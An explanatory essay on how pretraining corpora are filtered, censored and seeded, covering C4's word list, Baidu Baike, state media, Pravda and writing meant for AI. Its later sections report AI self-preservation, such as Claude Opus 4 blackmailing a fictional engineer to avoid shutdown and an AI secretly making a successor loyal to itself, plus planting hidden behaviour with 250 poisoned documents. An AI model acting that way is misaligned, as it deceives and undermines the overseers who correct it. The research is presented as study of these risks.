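Google researchers built C4, an English corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. They deleted every page that contained at least one word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to clean up a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without this step. The filter removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

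A classifier then estimated which variety of English each page was in:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read 50 such pages, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay". The list therefore removed much of what its users wanted to exclude, but it also removed debates about same-sex marriage.

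The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks because the classifier was trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled as that dialect. Even in the best score band, the speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages. Many of the rest were strings of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the text that the list removed, and that was counted as African American English, was probably spam.

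### Wealthy schools and the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 scored web pages by how much they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was large, urban, or in an area with expensive homes and many college graduates.

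Each effect was small. Doubling local home values raised the average score by 1 percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. But these advantages tend to occur together. By the study's estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than a similar school in a wholly rural county where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so location is a poor guide to any one school's score.

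The filter's scores mostly reflected subject and formality and had little to do with accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well. For essays by people learning English, the exam question mattered far more to the score than the grade did. Essays about advertising scored well, and essays about group travel, which invited personal stories, scored badly.

### How newer filters choose

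Developers have since changed their examples of a good page. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), developers trained the widely used DCLM filter on synthetic instructions and answers, and on popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rates pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those ratings then scores the whole corpus.

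Such a filter may rely on few human judgements. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), people labelled 50 Romanian texts. The team added 50 translated English texts that already had scores, and used all 100 to choose the model that would label everything else. A filter may not even need examples in the language it filters. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a classifier trained only on English examples still improved models trained on English and 20 other languages. This takes little effort, but it applies one idea of a useful page, formed in English, to all 21 languages.

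Filtering improves test results modestly. In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), filtering by educational value raised a small model's results by 1.4% and a larger one's by 0.5%. The DCLM filter raised them by 2.0% and 1.5%.

Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 corpora. It made up about 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which was barely filtered, and 0.03% in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational content, the share was 0.0009%, about 30 times lower than in FineWeb. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 scored African American English lower than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, so moving away from that standard has not clearly reduced the bias.

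Filters also differ in whom they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven of them on web pages that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. These are the results for Western men and women under four of the filters:

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% |
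| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That is true of the word lists, but the quality filters, which removed far more text, removed a larger share of the men than of the women. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Most models come without the scripts outsiders need to repeat the filtering, so audits like these mostly cover open corpora.

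Developers usually keep a filter if it raises test scores, which works only where a test exists. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted web text by region and cultural topic. It found some text for every combination, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100, and 21% of the combinations had no test. A filter could remove most of the text for an untested combination without lowering any score the developer checks.

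### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

Researchers can test whether missing text changes what software learns by comparing sources with different limits on what writers may say, such as Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. Baidu Baike, the domestic alternative, had 16 times as many entries by 2019. Baidu reviews edits before publishing them and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that Baidu Baike returned an error when they tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests that the army crushed in Beijing.

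Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings from the two encyclopedias. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 300, that represents a word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The study scored each political word *t* like this:

*s*(*t*) = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

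Suppose "election" has an average similarity of 0.30 to positive words and 0.25 to negative words in Wikipedia's embeddings, but 0.22 and 0.27 in Baidu's. Its score is the positive similarity minus the negative, which is 0.05 for Wikipedia and −0.05 for Baidu. Researchers subtract Wikipedia's score from Baidu's for many related words, average the differences, and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. If the average difference is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the effect size is −0.5, which is medium by convention.

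The study used two sets of positive and negative words. One came from Chinese propaganda themes and contrasted stability and prosperity with chaos and decline. The other was a general dictionary of praise and criticism. A negative figure means that Baidu's embeddings were less favourable than Wikipedia's:

| Subject | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
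| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

Word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike linked freedom and protest with chaos, but not with bad things in general. The results for dissidents were inconsistent, probably because Baidu Baike had so little about them. Of 18 people the Chinese Communist Party denounces, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is smaller.

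Yang and Roberts then trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same training headlines but different embeddings. The most accurate type was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, but the two versions made different mistakes. A simpler classifier using Baidu's embeddings gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. The differences between the two sets of embeddings were smaller in the most accurate type, but they remained clear for headlines about freedom, protest and people the party admires, though not for those about elections.

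Besides censorship, the encyclopedias differ in their contributors, who may hold different views and write about different things. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, partly because it also influences who becomes an editor and what that person knows. Wikipedia is also an imperfect example of uncensored writing, since earlier research found that a 2005 block of the site reduced contributions even from people outside mainland China.

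### State media in chatbots

Censorship can change a corpus through deletion alone. Suppose 100 pages discuss a politician, 20 of them from state media. If censors delete 60 of the other 80, state media's share rises from 20% to 50%. Governments also publish a great deal of text, rarely behind a paywall.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such text into chatbots in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and articles from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. In CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from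 known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

Commercial models had probably trained on such text too. They completed 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from state media when given the first half of each.

The team then gave extra pretraining to Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so topic alone does not explain the difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy, a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country, while a version trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web pages still called it autocratic. The experiment is good evidence that adding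 state text can change a model's judgements, but it did not test the effect of censors removing critics' writing.

The team looked for the same pattern in a commercial model by asking GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on other subjects.

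Other explanations are possible. People who write in Chinese may think better of China without any government telling them to, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language. The team therefore looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but showed little difference or were slightly more critical where it was free. Ordinary patriotism would produce that pattern only if it were stronger in countries with less press freedom. But those countries also differ in other ways, including wealth and how much text they put online, and in this comparison a model judged the answers instead of people.

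Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the main tests on newer models in 2026. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries, and the models completed more state media phrases than their predecessors. All of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

Languages with little text online are more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the web text in some of them, with the highest share in Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filter Russian text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views, such as LGBT rights. The filter keeps the official view from dominating, but it cannot supply what Russians would have written if they had been free to.

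### Removing a subject on purpose

The strongest test of exclusion is to train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus with chosen text removed, then compare them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether filtering could keep an open model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Open models need this kind of protection because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

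The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version also used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore flagged documents that were harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The team measured the lost knowledge with a public test of related but less dangerous facts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The team saw no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading or 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area, but it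 warns that removing so much text could have effects the tests do not cover.

The gap also lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens about the missing subject, because the filtered models had little knowledge to recover. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it were much easier to undo. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough, since those models still held the knowledge.

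The filtered models did well when each question came after a passage containing the answer, which largely removed the gap. They could read and reason about the subject but had not learned its facts.

Excluding text may affect a model's attitudes differently from its knowledge of facts. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the models trained on the rest were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on particular documents. If they are right, a censor could remove an obscure event from a model by deleting a few hundred pages, but would have to change far more text to make the model express dislike of democracy. This is still a hypothesis, and experiments with text about AI suggest that pretraining can influence some tendencies.

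The result shows that a model can lose a body of knowledge while its general scores stay the same. However, these models were small, and a technical subject with its own vocabulary is unusually easy to filter. The result does not show how much a model loses when a filter removes a dialect or a region's news, since much of what those pages contain also appears elsewhere.

### Three kinds of absence

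Text can be missing from a corpus because nobody recorded it, because its owner refused, or because a curator filtered it out. The evidence and the remedy differ in each case:

| Kind of absence | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Everyday conversation in African American English | Speakers, by writing or recording |
| Recorded but refused | A medical publisher's pages | The owner, by agreeing |
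| Filtered out | A legal page containing a listed word | The curator, by changing the filter |

The evidence on unrecorded material is the weakest, because nobody can train a comparison model on text that doesn't exist. Audits can only show that it is missing. Deas and colleagues found that most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and tweets in the same dialect, but few such transcripts are online. Looser filters would bring in more lyrics and tweets, but little conversation. The native speakers agreed that some C4 pages contained the dialect, but thought 51% of those pages were unlikely to have been written by someone who spoke it. Some were from companies' social media accounts.

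The best evidence on material whose owners refuse its use in training comes from the experiments that left out sites blocking AI crawlers, where the loss was slight except in medicine. Refused material sometimes ends up in a corpus anyway. Lee and colleagues found many images in a training dataset despite their hosts' objections. When refused material is missing, its owner wanted it left out, so a developer should not treat the gap as a defect and fill it without asking.

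The evidence is strongest for filtering, from O'Brien and colleagues, and filtering is also the easiest to remedy because the pages still exist. Censorship can leave developers nothing to collect, either because a law frightens people out of writing or because censors delete a page before any crawler reaches it. Some censored text remains available, however. Developers outside China can still collect Chinese Wikipedia, which is blocked within the country.

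Post-training can teach a model to present several views of a government or to admit that it doesn't know something, but it is a poor way to supply a large body of missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, 300 million tokens failed to close the gap. That is about half the amount of Somali text in the three collections described earlier, and far more than most post-training projects collect from people. Ordinary post-training also doesn't reliably remove a slant. Waight and colleagues trained their Llama models on the state media articles and then gave them standard post-training in English, but the models still favoured the government when answering in Chinese.

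Web search can fill more gaps, but only if the page exists, its owner allows the search tool to read it, and the tool finds it. *Deep Ignorance* gave the model the right passage, which is easier than finding one. A user who has never heard of an event will not ask about it, and a model that has never learned of it may not search for it. Search also draws on the same web as pretraining. A political question in Uyghur may well return state media, and a question in Greenlandic may return a machine translation that no speaker has checked.

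## Writing meant for AI models to learn from

A writer who thinks future models will lack some knowledge can publish it where a crawler will find it. Some essayists write partly to inform future models, and some organisations produce text in bulk to change what chatbots tell people.

### The case for writing now

The largest contributor to the argument is Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who recognised early that larger models would keep improving. Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing out of fear of AI keep their knowledge, values and preferences out of future models. Gwern would pay to have gwern.net included in training corpora, and publishes code with long explanations so that models will get better at helping with similar work.

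Early contributions might influence every later model, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. In an interview quoted in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Gwern says that people who write are "voting on the future of the shoggoth". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and a joking name for a large AI model. The comparison to voting is imperfect, because a curator can discard a page or count it more than once without telling its author.

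Early influence may also fade. Suppose an idea appears in 1% of the text on a subject, and a model trained on that text repeats it 1% of the time. If the next corpus is half model output and half new human writing that doesn't mention the idea, the idea's share falls to 0.5%, and to 0.25% the round after. The share grows only if people keep repeating the idea or if something favours it, such as raters who prefer answers that include it.

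The economist Tyler Cowen brought the argument to a wider audience in a January 2025 Bloomberg column, *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*. He reports using language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects other people to do the same, so a writer who persuades the models even slightly will reach more readers. He advises writers to make their work free to read and to be nice to AI systems, which might then treat the writers as important, though he calls this conjecture.

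Both writers also hope that models will preserve something of them. Cowen thinks his descendants could ask a model what he believed. The introduction to Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* describes writing as a way to leave traces from which future historians could reconstruct a person. Nobody can test that hope yet, but researchers have begun to test whether text about AI changes how models behave.

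### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that writing for AI models will influence them much. In *Writing For The AIs*, he imagines publishing a good argument for atheism. If a model averages everything in its corpus, his essay has little effect among thousands of years of writing about religion. If a superintelligent model thinks the question through for itself, its reasoning will go further than his essay's. The essay matters only if the model falls somewhere between these cases, and Alexander sees no theory of how AI systems form their views under which it would. He also expects companies to train their models to stay neutral on religion, whatever the corpus contains.

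This works well against arguments on subjects that many people have written about, but less well against first-hand facts, which reasoning alone cannot supply. If the beekeeper is one of four people who have described a disease in her valley's hives, she has written a quarter of the evidence. A future model might have far more expertise in bee diseases than she does and still have no other source for what she saw.

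Alexander accepts that he can teach models facts, since ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own posts. He thinks this work is useful only until models can review published evidence as well as he does, which he expects soon. This applies more to summaries like his than to the beekeeper's observations.

He is also uneasy about wanting to influence a model's values. A model would need some basic commitment to fairness before it cared what people thought, and he does not want to impose his personal tastes on people in the year 3000. But staying silent would leave more influence to people with fewer scruples about it, so the corpus still would not be neutral.

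### Goedecke's narrower case

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about working at technology companies, wants models to pass his ideas on to other people. In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, he compares this to appearing on a podcast. He agrees with Alexander that trying to influence a model's personality is pointless, because it may be impossible, and if it does work, AI companies will take control of it.

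Goedecke's example is "glue work", a term that the engineer Tanya Reilly popularised for the coordination that holds a team together. When he asked GPT-5 about coordination work, the model used the term immediately. Many more people have discussed Reilly's talk than have read or heard it, and the model probably learned the term mostly from those discussions. This is good evidence that popular ideas reach models, but little evidence about an unknown writer's chances. The term also spread further than Reilly's name, which is fine for a writer who only wants to be useful.

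Goedecke recommends writing more, avoiding paywalls and keeping pages simple enough for a crawler to read. He would not change his style, and he rejects Cowen's advice to be nice, because a model does not choose which parts of its training data to learn from. He concedes that this is a bad plan for anyone who sells their writing, since readers could get a reasonably good copy of it from a chatbot for free.

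### Four models and what they read about AI

Some people worry that stories about murderous computers could teach models to behave badly. An AI system is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people it is meant to serve, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on text about misaligned AI makes a model more likely to choose misaligned behaviour.

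They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- **Unfiltered.** This model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
- **Filtered.** The team removed text that mentioned AI or sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This took out about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating other pages.
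- **Bad examples added.** The team kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
- **Good examples added.** The team added the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

The synthetic documents included imitation research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

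To measure misalignment, the team used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the wording and answer order.

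The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 back, to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations. These are the results before post-training:

| Model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
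| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the new questions, while the small effect of bad examples did not. Random choices would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% looks more like random choice than a consistent tendency to misbehave.

Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing on the subject does some harm. But the filter removed neutral discussion along with the frightening stories, so it is unclear which kind was responsible. Adding good examples worked better than removing text. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model was trained on no examples of an AI facing such a choice, whereas the good examples often describe an AI that considers the wrong action and rejects it.

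### What remained after post-training

The team then gave all four models the same post-training, including about 176,000 safety examples, but the difference remained. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

The model trained on examples of bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This result fits poorly with the advice to stop writing about the dangers of AI. However, some of the harm lasted when the team added bad examples only late in training.

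The good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The team trained each model only once, so some of that drop could be due to chance. The models were also too small for realistic tests on long tasks, and choosing the right answer to a question is much easier than behaving well under pressure. The post-training safety examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users. Examples aimed at deception or resisting shutdown might have closed more of the gap.

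### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI

The closest thing to a replication comes from Anthropic. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave experimental models extra training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. The largest version of this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

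Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the blackmail mainly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". One of Kutasov and colleagues' results supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it were continuing a story about an AI instead of acting as Claude.

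But improving a model with good stories does not show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. Good stories could help even if the model had learned blackmail from something else, such as stories about desperate people. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to remove the stories about evil AI, train the model again and repeat the blackmail test.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a more efficient remedy than stories. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on a group of similar tests from 22% to about 1%. The quality of the advice evidently mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution more closely.

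### What these experiments mean for one writer

None of this shows that one person's ordinary writing has an effect. Someone who publishes 2,000 words a week for 40 years produces about 4.2 million words, or roughly 5.5 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples, 1% of their corpus, which is as much as 1,000 such writers would produce. Reaching the same share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 18,000 writers.

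The content also differed from a lifetime of one person's essays on economics or beekeeping. For each matching question, the team had about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. The experiment also measured how a model predicts an AI will behave, which may be easier to change than the views it expresses on a tax or a religion, because post-training and the rest of the corpus cover those subjects so heavily.

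Smaller amounts of text can work if a developer adds them at the right point in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from about 500 million tokens added in a short stage at the end of training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as much synthetic text throughout. Anthropic reduced misbehaviour significantly with only 14 million tokens of stories, which three prolific writers could produce in their lifetimes. But those writers could not have added their work to the last stage of training as Anthropic did, so Anthropic's position as curator mattered more than the number of words.

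A direct test of Gwern's claim would compare two models that differ only in whether their corpus included one author's work. The researchers would also have to decide how to handle quotations and discussions of that author, which Goedecke thinks account for most of the author's influence.

### When 250 documents are enough

The amount of text may still be a poor guide to its influence on a model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), which found that about 250 malicious documents planted in training data could give a model a simple hidden behaviour. The number was roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the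 smallest.

Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier work, including the theorem about groups that plant a signal in a classifier's data, had measured a group's power by its share of the data. On that view, a larger corpus should have made the model harder to influence.

The result is narrow. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier research found more harmful behaviours were harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not try to change a model's opinions. The behaviour they planted probably had little competition, because ordinary pages did not train the model to behave differently in the same circumstances, whereas an essay about God competes with millions of others.

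A sincere writer has the best chance under similar conditions, on a subject that few other people have covered, though propagandists can look for such subjects too. The beekeeper's account of a local disease might matter because few others have written about it, but the experiment did not test facts of that kind.

### Silverbook's 5,000 novels

Aaron Silverbook tried to supply a large volume of stories in which AI behaves well. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he estimated that training sets contained about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that AI misbehaved in 70% of it. Because models could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, he estimated that doubling the 300 million words in which AI behaves well would cost $7,000.

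All these figures are guesses. If they are right, 5,000 novels of that length would raise the share of AI fiction that depicts well-behaved AI from 30% to 53%. The novels would still be a tiny part of a modern corpus, and a curator might remove them as near-copies or poor writing.

The idea began as a joke. Critics of AI safety research had claimed that talking about dangerous AI could bring it into existence, an effect known as "hyperstition". In a sceptical post, Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project replied that, if so, a few thousand books about friendly AI would solve the problem. Alexander later awarded Silverbook $5,000 to produce them, according to an announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025).

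Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes how he used AI models to write stories. The models wrote poor plots, so he gave them existing ones, many from public-domain classics. One story retells *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. Alexander's readers suggested about 200 plots, but most lacked enough structure for a model to follow.

For a second corpus, Silverbook's team had models write 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who are always good to people. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, then trained a model on the stories and told it that it was one of these beings. The aim was to give the model a new character to imitate, so that the stories would not have to outweigh everything people had written about evil AI.

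Silverbook's second progress report, *Special Persona Training*, describes the results as mildly positive. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings were always good seemed to work better than stories, so Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction. He called the stories "far too repetitive for human enjoyment" but not repetitive enough for training. He also worried about misleading a deployed model into thinking it was an angel. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction, but their stories also explained why a character acted well, and they combined the stories with other documents.

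Silverbook set out to flood the internet with stories, but they had their clearest effect on research when he gave them directly to the people training a model. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of his team's stories in some of their experiments. Like a Common Voice volunteer, he donated to a known project, and the researchers could decide how much of his work to use.

### The Pravda network

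The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims, many of them about Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it began in April 2022 and has grown to cover 49 countries in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, linked the network to at least 207 false claims.

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. It concluded that the network, by flooding search results and web crawlers, was distorting how language models present news. Others call this "grooming" a model.

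In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, while Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda sites.

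The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five based on obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. If the only pages about a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia come from Pravda, a chatbot that searches the web will find Pravda. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that called a claim disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

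Those are serious faults in an estimate of how often ordinary users see propaganda, and the 5% figure is more credible than NewsGuard's figure of one third. Even 5% is probably too high for everyday use, because few people ask about claims this specific. But the smaller study also has limits, since it used 13 questions, all in English, on a single day, and the chatbots it tested are now old.

Its argument against deliberate manipulation is also weaker than its title suggests. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce citations on a wide range of questions. But a propagandist who understood data voids would target obscure subjects, where 150 websites have little competition. A data void can explain why grooming works, so finding one doesn't show that nobody is grooming. Alyukov and colleagues also accept that people may create some voids deliberately.

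Neither audit shows what the models learned in pretraining, because these chatbots could search the web. To find out, researchers would have to turn search off, or use the network's pages to repeat the experiment that Waight and colleagues ran on Chinese state media.

Of the 30 chatbot answers that cited Pravda without supporting a false claim, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could lead readers to think a made-up claim was really in dispute. Only one of the 30 identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

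### Telling a contribution from manipulation

A curator cannot tell sincere writers from manipulators by whether they want to influence models, since sincere writers such as Cowen and Silverbook openly want to. Machine-written text is not a reliable sign of manipulation either, because researchers used it in both of the experiments that made models behave better.

Fact-checking would catch many of Pravda's stories, but a curator cannot check billions of pages by hand, and quality filters mostly sort text by subject and style. Fact-checking also doesn't help a curator decide whether to include a novel about a kind robot or an essay on what people owe their parents.

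Openness is a better test. Silverbook published his novels as a labelled collection and explained what they were for, so a curator can include them, limit them or leave them out. Scattering the same text across thousands of websites under invented names would have been much closer to manipulation. The test is harder to apply once other people copy the novels without the label.

A curator can also count independent sources instead of pages. Suppose three separately owned local newspapers and all 150 Pravda sites each publish one article about an event. The Pravda network accounts for 98% of the coverage if the curator counts pages, but only a quarter if the curator counts owners. However, propagandists have good reason to hide who owns a site, and 150 rewritten versions of an article are harder to detect than exact copies.

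Honest groups can also look coordinated. If 200 speakers of a small language agreed to write about their town's history, a spam filter might remove their pages because many similar ones by new authors had appeared at once. A curator could ask the organisers who the writers are, how they know what they report and whether they would correct mistakes. Because this takes time, a developer could reserve it for subjects where a few hundred pages would make up most of the evidence.

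Removing the Pravda network from a corpus would not fix the shortage of reliable sources that made it useful, and a chatbot could still find its pages through a web search. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn chatbots when a subject has few reliable sources, and should work with news organisations to cover it. An Armenian journalist's careful report on the country's laboratories would probably change more chatbot answers than another essay about God, because it would give search engines a better source to find.
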